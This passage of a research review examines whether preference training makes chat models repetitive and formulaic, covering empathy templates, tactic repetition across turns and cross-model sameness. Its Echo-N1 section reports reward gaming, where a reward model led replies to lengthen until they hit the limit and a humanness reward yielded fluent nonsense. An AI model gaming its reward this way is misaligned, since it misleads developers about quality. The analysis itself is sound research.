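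### Stock phrases and formatting

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) measured how often 24 stylistic features, including bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appeared in 1,000 outputs from each model. It divided each feature's frequency in the outputs by its frequency in a large sample of training text to get an amplification ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both.

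Mahapatra concludes that RLHF does not make the distortion worse, because none of four pairs of models showed a statistically significant change:

| Model | Average ratio, pretrained | Average ratio, chat version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

The test did not detect a difference (p = 0.26), but that does not show that there is none. The ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a test on 24 very uneven features could easily miss an effect of that size. In the OLMo chat model, headings alone were about 2,100 times as common as in the training text, and that one feature accounts for more than four fifths of the average.

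The design also can't isolate the effect of preference training, because it compares pretrained models with finished chat models that have had both SFT and preference training. The training text also includes novels and news stories, which rarely need headings or numbered lists, while answers to questions often do.

The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B overused "delve into" more than any other model, at about 178 times the rate in the training-text sample. Preference training can't have caused that. Llama's pretraining data may have included text from earlier chatbots, though the sample also came from a different collection, because Meta does not publish Llama's own.

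### A collapse blamed on the wrong method

Much of the popular belief that RLHF makes models repetitive comes from experiments on OpenAI models in 2022. When people asked davinci, an early GPT-3 model, for a random number between 0 and 100, its answers were fairly evenly spread, with 42 slightly more common. A later model, text-davinci-002, strongly favored 97. When given the start of a comic story about a chatbot's lawyer, it repeatedly had the lawyer walk out almost at once. When asked whether bugs are real, it often replied that there was no simple answer.

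The people who ran the tests assumed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and for months hardly anyone contradicted them. OpenAI later explained in its documentation that it had instead used supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7.

That method falls between SFT and preference training. The model learned to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, but it never trained on rejected ones. Some of the top-rated outputs may have come from OpenAI's RLHF models, since the company drew them from all its models. The case shows that a model can become very predictable without itself being trained by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that ordinary SFT causes collapse or rule out RLHF as a contributing cause.

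The next model, text-davinci-003, was actually trained with RLHF. In a follow-up test, it did not show the same strong bias toward 97. Across four prompts that asked for random numbers, neither it nor text-davinci-002 was consistently more predictable than code-davinci-002, the pretrained model behind both. Earlier comparisons had used the wrong pretrained model, davinci. Some of the original examples were also weaker than they had seemed. On the question about bugs, text-davinci-002 began with a version of "no simple answer" only about 36% of the time, and it was slightly more likely to begin with "Yes".

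Critics of the follow-up replied that random numbers were a poor test. People who asked text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT for poetry got cheerful rhyming verses in four-line stanzas, sometimes after asking for no rhymes. A model can have many options for each word and still produce the same kind of text. In an extreme case, OpenAI researchers trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories all turned into wedding parties. Measuring how predictable each token is would probably not reveal this sameness, because there are many ways to describe a wedding. The Olmo 3 results support the critics here, since variety of wording rose while variety of meaning fell.

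Some predictability is desirable. If a user asks whether a claim is true and the model puts the chance at 80%, the best reply is "Probably" every time. If the model instead sampled "true" or "false" in proportion to that estimate, it would tell one user in five that the claim is false. Predictability is a flaw when the user wants a poem or a random number, because a person who asks twice wants two different results.

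*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) studied 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write as different kinds of author. Hamilton attributes this to overfitting during alignment training. The trend matches user reports, but OpenAI changed its data and methods between versions, so the comparison can't show which change caused the decline.

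### What judges preferred, and what nobody measured

The case for preference training rests on quality, and there the comparisons mostly agree. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare replies with the pretrained model's on Alpaca and PRISM, and score replies to WildBench on a scale from −8 to 10:

| Model | Alpaca, wins | PRISM, wins | WildBench, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think after SFT | 84.3% | 92.5% | 4.3 |
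| Think after DPO | 95.2% | 95.7% | 5.1 |
| Instruct after SFT | 48.7% | 84.0% | 4.5 |
| Instruct after DPO | 73.9% | 93.1% | 5.2 |

DPO improved all six results. The gains on PRISM and WildBench are modest, partly because SFT had already produced most of the improvement. A GPT model judged some of Instruct's training pairs, so a GPT judge's scores may be biased toward Instruct.

Preference-trained models also won most comparisons with their SFT versions in experiments by Kutalev and Markoff and by Singhal and colleagues. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, however, models trained with a reward for length alone did about as well.

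A judge may prefer a reply because it is more specific, longer, more accurate or better organized, so a higher win rate doesn't show which fault training fixed. None of these comparisons had raters mark replies as generic or specific. The closest substitute is the variety among replies to different messages, which generic replies reduce. Kirk and colleagues found slightly less of this variety after RLHF, but they measured it in summaries, which have to mention what a post is about. The small drop could come from a more uniform style rather than less content.

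None of the studies in this group tests all five failures in a conversation with several turns. They don't rate empathy, and they sample alternative replies to one message without following what the model would say next. A model that gives fewer than two really different replies to a PRISM message doesn't necessarily repeat itself from turn to turn. By the second turn, its input includes its first reply and the user's reaction, so even a model that always gives the same answer to the same input could say something new. Whether chat models do this depends on what they have learned about their own earlier replies, which sixteen separate answers to an opening message can't show.

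## What finished chat models write, compared with people

Readers usually rate supportive messages from released chat models as more empathetic than messages from people. But the models follow much the same plan in each message, reuse tactics from one turn to the next, and often offer the same ideas as other companies' models. These findings show which failures remain after all training, but not which training stage caused those failures or fixed others.

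### A common plan for supportive replies

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) developed the list of ten empathy tactics in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* and used it to compare messages from people and models. In Study 1, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to 101 Reddit posts about problems in areas such as relationships, work and mental health. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 each replied to all 101 posts. Another 500 people then rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

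The human replies averaged 3.71, and the three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Length doesn't explain the gap, because Llama and Qwen wrote shorter replies (about 147 and 166 words) than people did (234 words).

Study 2 had no empathy ratings but was much larger. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B replied to 1,000 Reddit posts. The researchers used the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words under each post as the human reply.

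The researchers searched the Study 1 replies for an order of tactics that fitted as many of them as possible. In the template they found, a reply may open with an expression of sympathy. It then restates the person's situation, treats their feelings as normal, or does both. A word of sympathy or encouragement may come next, followed by practical material, which can be advice, information or more paraphrasing. The rest of the reply alternates between emotional and practical material. This invented reply to someone who has just received a rejection letter fits from start to finish:

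| Sentence | Tactic | Place in the template |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry to hear that." | Emotional expression | Optional opening |
| "You prepared for weeks, and they sent you two lines." | Paraphrasing | Restating and validating |
| "Anyone would feel crushed." | Validation | Restating and validating |
| "Take tonight off before you apply anywhere else." | Advice | Practical |
| "Most people go through several interviews before they get an offer." | Information | Practical |
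| "One panel's decision doesn't measure your ability." | Reappraisal | Emotional |
| "Tomorrow you could ask them for feedback." | Advice | Practical |

Most of the models' replies fit the template, and most of the human replies don't. The last column shows how much of a fitting reply's sequence of tactics the template covers, on average:

| Study | Writer | Replies that fit | Share of a fitting reply covered |
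|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People with psychology degrees | 40% | 82% |
| 1 | GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% |
| 1 | Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% |
| 1 | Qwen2.5 | 90% | 92% |
| 2 | Reddit commenters | 6% | 90% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 69% | 88% |
| 2 | Llama 3.3 | 83% | 91% |
| 2 | Qwen3 | 60% | 81% |

The Study 2 figures are a real test of the template, because the researchers fixed it before they looked at those replies. But the template is loose, since after the opening it allows the seven of the ten tactics in the emotional and practical groups to come in any order. A reply fails to match mainly because it opens differently, or because the writer asks a question, offers personal help or tells their own story before completing the pattern.

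Personal stories probably account for much of the gap in Study 2. They appeared in 68% of the Reddit comments, 17% of the replies from people with psychology degrees, and none of the models' replies in Study 1. A chatbot would be lying if it claimed to have once lost a job, so an honest one can't vary its replies this way, but it could easily ask more questions. Only 1% to 11% of the models' replies in Study 1 contained questions, depending on the model.

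The prompt also told the models to write an empathetic reply as a peer supporter, whereas nobody asked the Reddit commenters to be empathetic. The 40% from Study 1 is therefore the fairer figure for people. It might be too high, because the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the paid writers had used AI.

Study 2 used a language model to label the tactics. The model's labels matched the human labels from Study 1 only moderately well, with an average F1 of 0.70. Some of its mistakes, such as confusing advice with information, wouldn't affect the fit because the template treats the two alike.

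The models' replies resemble one another more closely than people's replies do, but a reader can't see this from a single reply. In Study 1, a model's reply contained 5.1 to 5.5 different tactics on average, compared with 5.5 for a human reply. The models also favored roughly the same tactics as people, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between model and human tactic frequencies.

### How far to trust the empathy ratings

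Chatbots have received high empathy ratings in many studies. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with health workers such as physicians, surgeons and nurses. Raters found the chatbots significantly more empathetic in all but two, both about dermatology. Across the 13 studies whose results could be pooled, all of which used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite a 2026 review by Ong and colleagues in which all 19 comparisons favored AI, with a smaller average advantage of 0.54 standard deviations.

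The medical studies have serious weaknesses. Their raters judged written text, which leaves out a doctor's voice and face, and they were usually not the patients who had asked the questions. In 14 of the 15 studies, researchers measured empathy with an unvalidated method, often a single question. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be serious in six studies and moderate in the rest.

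Some of the advantage may also come from length, since health workers with many messages to answer have little time to write. In one study, ChatGPT wrote a full and a brief answer to questions for plastic surgeons. Medical students rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathetic than the staff's overall, but the brief answers were not significantly better than the staff's. Study 1 by Gueorguieva and colleagues is stronger evidence of an advantage apart from length, because two of the models used shorter replies and still beat people who had been asked to give their best.

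People respond less warmly to a message when they believe a machine wrote it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes nine studies by Rubin and colleagues in which 6,282 participants found the same AI-written replies more empathetic and supportive when the researchers attributed them to humans. People who use a chatbot normally know what it is, so blind ratings probably overstate how much empathy they perceive. However, the experiments changed only the label, so they don't show that a reply labeled as AI would be rated below one that a person wrote.

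Even with these problems, it would be hard to call current chat models generally cold. Most no longer respond to a user whose dog has died with facts about the breed's lifespan.

### The same tactics from turn to turn

Ratings of single messages can't detect repetition across a conversation. To look for it, Zhan and colleagues analyzed 322 logged conversations in which users had sought emotional support from a chatbot, with 1,719 chatbot replies in total. They compared these with 50 conversations in which the supporter was a person. Tactic stickiness, the chance that a tactic recurs in the next reply, was about twice as high for the models:

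| Supporter | Pairs of successive replies | Tactic stickiness | Bigram overlap | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 265 | 0.27 | 0.022 | 0.865 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,066 | 0.52 | 0.100 | 0.860 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.56 | 0.089 | 0.858 |
| Llama 2 70B | 103 | 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.860 |

BERTScore is almost the same in every row, so a researcher who relied on it would have missed the difference.

The models most often gave advice (64% to 89% of their replies) and information (63% to 80%). They asked questions in 25% to 34% of replies, compared with 42% for people. They were also most likely to repeat the tactics they used most, so a user who didn't want advice the first time would probably get more of it.

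Some of the gap may come from length, since the human replies averaged only about 21 words. The models are also old. GPT-3.5 supplied 76% of the model pairs, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 both date from 2023. Qwen3-4B, a newer but very small model, had a stickiness of 0.57 when given a plain instruction to be empathetic. That figure is not directly comparable, because people, not the model, wrote the earlier replies in its conversations.

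High stickiness isn't always a fault. In one conversation published by Zhan and colleagues, a human supporter asks a burned-out worker a question in each of five successive replies. By the tags shown, 4 of the 7 tactics in the first four replies recur in the reply that immediately follows, which gives a stickiness of 57%, slightly above the models' averages. But each question invites the worker to say something new, because they cover how long the feeling has lasted, the new job, what the person still enjoys, life at home, and whether they have talked to anyone. Repeated advice or reassurance is less likely to do this, yet the measure counts both kinds of repetition equally.

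Higher stickiness correlates modestly with users' lower willingness to return (ρ = −0.287). Ratings of success, engagement and how positive the interaction felt were also lower when stickiness was higher, but these correlations were weaker, between −0.16 and −0.18, and could easily be due to chance. An unsolved problem might also explain the link with willingness to return, since it could lead a user both to keep asking for and receiving advice and to leave dissatisfied.

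### The same ideas from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested many kinds of requests beyond supportive conversation. They collected about 26,000 open-ended messages from real chatbot users and chose 100 for close study, including requests for mottos, product descriptions and metaphors. More than 70 models answered each of the 100 messages 50 times, at a temperature of 1 with nucleus sampling.

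The researchers then measured the average similarity between a model's 50 answers to one message, using the cosine between their embeddings. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety, reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues plotted 25 models' metaphors about time and found two clusters, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

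*Artificial Hivemind* includes models only up to 2025. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated part of the work on 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked the models for metaphors about twelve topics, and responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. The newer models were about as repetitive as the older ones by this measure.

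The same researchers doubt that a high similarity score means two answers express the same idea. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated messages, which have a similarity of about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same message would score far higher, because they share a topic, a format and many words. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same message that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8.

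The remaining effect is smaller but real. In the original study, 61% of pairs were above 0.8, which is still two to three times the share that different ideas would produce. Counting the ideas directly also supports the effect. A language model read 750 metaphors about time and noted what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other images, such as a glacier and a candle, were rarer still. In a set of answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The description of two clusters was wrong, mainly because the second cluster was so small.

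Time was also an unusually easy topic on which to find sameness, because a model's answers were more alike on it than on any of the other eleven topics. Some of the variety came from answers that listed several metaphors, as five of the 15 models tended to do. Of the answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

Changing the prompt made the answers somewhat less repetitive, so the models could evidently produce other images if a user knew to ask for them. When the prompt described the model as a poet known for startling images, or asked it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

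### How varied people are

A river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that always suggests it might be imitating people faithfully. Neither hivemind study has human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

In other studies that do include people, the models' answers are more alike than people's. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The average similarity was 0.535 among the language models' answers and 0.347 among people's. The models' answers were also longer, at 31 words against 12, and mentioned four themes, while a typical person mentioned one. Answers that cover more of the possible themes have more in common, so some of the difference in similarity could come from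 thoroughness.

According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett (2026) gave models and people standard creativity tests. Even after they adjusted for the structure of the answers, the models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were.

By a different measure, models also vary less than people when they rate emotions. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings on a six-point scale by calculating how many points each group effectively used. For the United States, the figure was 4.94 for people and 2.79 for models. The gaps for Mexico and Chile were about as large.

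Comparing many answers from one model with one answer each from many people makes the people look more varied, because they have different lives and opinions. One person who had to write fifty metaphors about time, without remembering the earlier ones, might also choose a river for most of them. The study of supportive replies has the same limitation. Its 27 trained writers each wrote several replies, but the published figures pool all the replies and don't show whether each writer reused a template of their own.

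Comparing a chatbot with a crowd is still right for some purposes. People who ask a chatbot for a wedding toast may all get ideas from the same model, whereas they would get ideas from many different people if they asked their friends. A fair test of whether a chatbot is duller than a single friend would involve collecting repeated answers from each person.

### Reward models and equally good replies

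Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect that an open-ended message can have several good answers. For each of 50 messages, they collected 25 human ratings of each of 15 answers and 25 human judgments on each of 10 pairs of answers. They compared the human averages with the scores from six leading reward models.

The reward models agreed less with people on answers of similar quality and on the answers that divided the human raters most. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, which would lead training to favor one of them for no good reason.

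This would matter a great deal if the score differences were large. When β is small, even a slight difference in reward makes one reply far more common than another, so arbitrary differences in a reward model's scores could produce recurring patterns in a chat model's replies.

The drop in agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, though. If five answers all deserve a 4 out of 5, their averages across 25 raters will still differ slightly by chance, and no reward model could predict those differences. The correlation between a model's scores and the human averages would be close to zero even if the model gave all five answers nearly the same score. When raters disagree more, their average is also less precise and harder to predict. To show that reward models separate equally good answers too sharply, researchers would need to report how far apart the models' scores are, which a correlation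 doesn't measure.

### Which stage of training is responsible

These studies compare finished models with people or with one another. None includes an SFT-only version of the models it tests, so none can separate the effects of pretraining, SFT and preference training. Jiang and colleagues say that explaining the cause is beyond the scope of their paper, but they suggest pretraining data, alignment, memorization and contamination with other models' outputs as possibilities.

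Some papers are less cautious. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that they converged on similar ones. The paper presents this finding as part of its argument that preference training pushes models towards a consensus. The result is consistent with that explanation, as the paper says, but models trained on the same scientific literature might converge without any preference training.

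The supportive template also has several plausible origins. Some human supporters write this way, so a model could have learned it from ordinary text. If developers used replies from an earlier chatbot as SFT examples, the pattern could have spread from one company's models to another's. Raters may also have preferred replies that acknowledged the person's feelings before giving advice, and preference training could then have made a common pattern nearly universal. The prompt probably contributed too, since every model was prompted for the same kind of reply.

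Researchers could test these explanations on the versions of Olmo 3 from each stage of training. If the SFT version's replies fitted the template as often as the final version's, preference training would not be the main cause. Researchers could also run a long conversation with each version to see at which stage tactic stickiness increases.

The evidence shows that preference training, as developers use it, hasn't eliminated sameness across samples or repetition across turns. It may have reduced or increased them.

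### Whether a good formula is a fault

Someone whose dog died this morning may read only one reply. If it is kind and relevant, it matters little to them that other bereaved people received something similar. People also use formulas in condolence cards and at funerals. Gueorguieva and colleagues do not judge whether the template is bad, but they suggest it is why the models are rated highly.

That explanation is plausible but untested. About 40% of the human replies in Study 1 also fitted the template, so the researchers could have checked whether those replies got higher ratings than the rest, but they report no such comparison. The models may have done well for other reasons, such as clearer writing or closer attention to the details of each post.

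The rating conditions also favored formulaic replies. Each rater read between four and eight replies, including at least one by a person, and had not talked with any of the writers before, so they would have had little chance to notice a pattern or get tired of it.

A formulaic reply can fail even someone who sees it only once, if their situation calls for something else. One post described rage over a video game that had led to self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo's reply expressed sympathy, acknowledged the problem and listed six suggestions, starting with limiting time on the game and ending with seeing a therapist. It asked no questions, not even whether the person was still in danger. The reply was warm and mostly sensible, and a rater might well give it a high score.

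A formula is hardest to justify for people who return to the same chatbot. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to miss the pattern at first but find it obvious after several conversations. A chatbot that remembered its users might adapt to them, but the researchers tested only single replies from models with no memory of the person.

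## Experiments that reward empathy or variety

Reinforcement learning that rewards empathy raises empathy scores, sometimes by a very large amount. But nearly all of those scores come from other language models, and the few comparisons with SFT show either a small advantage or one exaggerated by a poor SFT stage. An empathy reward can also make replies longer and more alike. Adding a reward for variety counteracts this, often with little loss of measured quality, but researchers have tested it almost entirely on one reply at a time.

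### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on conversations with simulated users. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays each user from a description of their personality, situation, goal for the conversation and hidden intention. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 estimates how the user would feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the user's next message. A conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the reward is the final emotion score divided by 100.

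This set-up isn't strictly preference training, because nobody compares replies. It does fix one weakness of standard RLHF, which scores a single exchange. If the simulated user responds to repetition as a person would, repeating a comforting phrase that has become irritating by the fourth turn can reduce the model's reward.

The researchers tried two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, each with and without a "thinking" step in which the model reasons in writing before it replies. These are the average final emotion scores in 100 new support scenarios and in everyday chat:

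| Model | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The best version left 9% of simulated users with a score below 10, compared with 76% before training. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell slightly, from 77.8% to 76.6%.

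DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to write replies that DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. Consistent with this, the best version nearly matched GPT-4o on emotional support, the task it was trained on, but trailed it by 19 points in everyday chat. Its support score also fell to 59.6 when the simulated user was more reserved and harder to persuade, although other models might also have scored lower with that user.

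The paper doesn't compare its models with one trained by SFT, so it can't show whether imitating good supportive conversations would have worked as well. Wang and colleagues report that models trained without the thinking step drifted towards safe phrases such as "I'm here for you" that would suit almost anyone, but they give no count of these phrases. The lack of a thinking step may not be the cause, because the instructions for these models also asked for brief, casual replies, which leave less room for detail.

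The researchers checked whether the models had learned to score well without becoming more supportive. Models usually do this by writing long replies. The PPO model with thinking at first wrote less than the version without it, and its output grew only after its scores were already high, so length probably doesn't explain the early gains. Repetition is harder to rule out. In the same model, the strategy the researchers call deep empathy became more than eight times as common during training, and praise also increased. The researchers didn't measure how often the model used the same strategy twice in a row.

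### Comparisons with SFT

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, compared a companion chatbot at three stages. They began with Qwen3-32B, an open chat model, fine-tuned it with SFT and then used reinforcement learning. To test it, they gave each version the same long conversations and had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose between the versions' replies to the last message:

| Comparison | Wins for the first model |
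|---|---|
| SFT against the original model | 35.2% |
| Reinforcement learning against SFT | 65.9% |
| Reinforcement learning against the original model | 79.9% |

SFT made the model worse at emotional conversation, and reinforcement learning then made it better than it had been before SFT. But this was a poor test of SFT, because only 4.45% of the fine-tuning examples were companionship dialogues. Most of the other specialized data was role-play, which the researchers blame for the drop.

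The three win rates are also hard to reconcile. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two imply that the final model should beat the original about 51% of the time, because the second step roughly cancels the first, but the judge preferred the final model 79.9% of the time. Evidently, either the judge's choices depended on more than a single overall quality score or the test was noisy, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

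The experiment relied too heavily on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini graded and rewrote the replies used to train the empathy reward model, although the people who had written the original dialogues checked its analysis. It also wrote a mediocre reference reply to each training message, and the chatbot earned a point only when the reward model rated its reply above that reference. A chatbot trained this way could learn to write replies that meet Gemini's standards but that people don't like.

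In a second test, the chatbot talked with 30 simulated users for 12 to 45 turns each. By the researchers' criteria, the original model helped none of them. The final model helped 14 according to the text of the paper, though its case-by-case table lists 17. The test didn't include the SFT version. The final model scored well on helping users see their problems differently but stayed below zero on emotional resonance in most conversations, which is surprising for a model trained on an empathy reward. Zhang and colleagues describe it as leaning towards rational analysis at the expense of acceptance.

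Training in the same project also led to gaming of the reward. One candidate reward model gave each reply a single score and picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs. When the researchers trained against it, replies lengthened within a few steps until they hit the limit, regardless of content. The preferred replies in the reward model's training data had usually been the longer ones. Its high test accuracy didn't rule out this problem, presumably because the test pairs had the same bias.

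The researchers had more success with a reward model that writes out its reasoning and compares each reply with the reference. It chose correctly in 93% of pairs on a stricter test, which required the same choice whichever reply came first, and training against it was stable. A second reward, for sounding human, also went wrong at first. When its judge was given the reply without the conversation, the chatbot learned to sound natural while making little sense in context.

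A smaller experiment allows a cleaner comparison of training methods. Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, used GPT-4o mini to rewrite about 50,000 real online exchanges between patients and doctors. The new questions expressed fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and the new answers kept the medical content but soothed the patient. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small chat model, on this data in different ways. SFT trained the model to imitate the soothing answers. DPO used those answers as the preferred replies and the doctors' original answers, which were often very brief, as the rejected ones.

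Emollama, a language model specialized in emotion, rated how strongly each reply expressed empathy, comfort and reassurance. The average was 0.54 for the untrained model, 0.64 after SFT and 0.67 after DPO. A third method, KTO, which uses replies individually marked good or bad instead of pairs, reached 0.63. Prompting the untrained model to respond to the patient's emotions also gave 0.64.

DPO had a slight advantage over SFT when both were trained on the same rewritten dialogues. The rejected answers were short and plain, so DPO could have learned to add emotional wording, which Emollama measures, without becoming more empathetic. DPO's replies also shared fewer words with the doctors' answers than the SFT model's did. A correct answer can use different words, but no doctors checked the replies for medical accuracy.

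### Training a model to change tactics

Unlike these experiments, a method called MINT rewards a model for doing something different from one turn to the next. Zhan and colleagues designed it after finding that chat models in logged conversations reuse tactics about twice as often as people. They trained two small Qwen3 chat models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. For each point in the logged conversations, the model wrote eight candidate replies, and the GRPO algorithm made those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

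The quality part of the reward came from PsychoCounsel, a reward model trained on more than 36,000 pairs of replies that language models wrote to counselling clients. The developers built the preferences by scoring each reply on seven expert-designed principles, and professional psychotherapists validated them. The reward therefore reflects professional ideas of good counselling, which may differ from what clients would choose.

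The second part rewards a reply for using different tactics from the previous one. The method turns the automatic tagger's labels into shares. Let P(k) be tactic k's share of the previous reply and Q(k) its share of the new one. The novelty score is the KL divergence between them, capped at 5:

novelty = Σₖ Q(k) log [Q(k) / P(k)]

A large value of this term increases the reward because it means the tactics have changed, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF reduces the reward. The method adds 0.1 to each of the ten tactic counts before calculating the shares, to avoid dividing by zero.

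Suppose a user has received a rejection letter, and the previous reply contained one sentence of validation and one of advice. With the added counts, validation and advice each have a share of 1.1/3, or 0.37, and the other eight tactics have 0.03 each. The table compares three candidates for the next reply, using invented quality scores. GRPO needs a common scale, so the method rescales both scores to give the lowest candidate 0 and the highest 1.

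| Candidate | Tactics | Novelty | Novelty, rescaled | Quality, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your disappointment makes complete sense. Maybe call a friend." | Validation, advice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| "Your disappointment makes complete sense. What did they write?" | Validation, questioning | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| "So you prepared for weeks and got two lines. What did they write?" | Paraphrasing, questioning | 1.60 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

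The average total is 1.07, so training would favor the second candidate, which is fairly good and partly new. But the worst candidate is also the most novel, so it ties with the best. Zhan and colleagues intended to credit variety only in supportive replies, but simply adding the scores sets no minimum for quality.

They also ran versions with other rewards. One used quality alone, and one added a bonus for keeping the probabilities of individual tokens spread out. For comparison, they tested untrained models with a plain instruction to be empathetic and with a prompt that defined the ten tactics, listed those already used and asked for new ones. The "by chance" column divides the tactics per reply by ten, which is roughly the stickiness of a model that ignores the previous turn:

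| Model and method | Words | Empathy (1–5) | Tactics per reply | Stickiness by chance | Measured stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, plain prompt | 70 | 3.60 | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 1.7B, prompt listing used tactics | 66 | 3.89 | 3.63 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 1.7B, quality reward | 199 | 4.42 | 6.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 1.7B, quality and token bonus | 168 | 4.38 | 5.85 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 1.7B, quality and novelty | 171 | 4.54 | 5.04 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
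| 4B, plain prompt | 75 | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 4B, prompt listing used tactics | 73 | 3.78 | 4.54 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 4B, quality reward | 205 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 4B, quality and token bonus | 149 | 4.58 | 5.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 4B, quality and novelty | 170 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Training on the counselling preferences alone raised both empathy and stickiness. When the novelty reward was added, empathy stayed high, while stickiness returned to its starting level in the smaller model and fell well below it in the larger one. The token bonus had much less effect on stickiness, probably because a model can vary its words while still validating and advising in every reply.

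The paper reports that MINT improved empathy by an average of 25.3% over the plain prompt. The quality reward alone improved it by about 23%, so rewarding novelty added little. The paper tests for statistical significance only against the plain prompt, so this small additional gain could be due to chance.

About 60% of the improvement from the quality reward came from one of the six empathy scales, the one for encouraging the person to say more. The smaller model's score on that scale rose from 1.55 to 4.56, while its validation score rose only from 3.76 to 4.47. Much of what the models learned was apparently to ask questions. The novelty reward cut unsolicited advice further, but in the larger model it also lowered validation from 4.58 to 4.11, a loss that isn't visible in the average.

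### Longer replies and stickiness

Training with the quality reward lengthened replies from about 70 words to about 200, even though the method reduced the reward for replies over 200 tokens. The longer replies had room for more tactics. With more tactics per reply, chance alone would give the smaller model a stickiness of 0.64, close to the measured 0.65.

The quality reward didn't make the models stickier relative to chance. The smaller model's stickiness was 0.06 above chance with the plain prompt and 0.01 above after training. In the larger model, the gap shrank from about 0.10 to 0.01. The estimate of chance is rough, so the small differences may not mean much. But the comparison suggests that the rise from 0.51 to 0.65 came from longer, fuller replies rather than more copying of the last turn.

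Users may not care about the distinction. Someone who gets sympathy, encouragement, advice and a question in every message will find the conversation repetitive, even if the model generates each reply without using its earlier ones.

With the novelty reward, the smaller model's stickiness was again 0.01 above chance, so its improvement over the quality reward came from using fewer tactics per reply. Only the larger model fell clearly below chance, at 0.42 against 0.47, which suggests that it had learned to avoid the tactics used in the previous turn. The prompt that listed used tactics brought stickiness to 0.40 in both models without training or longer replies, though their empathy scores stayed much lower.

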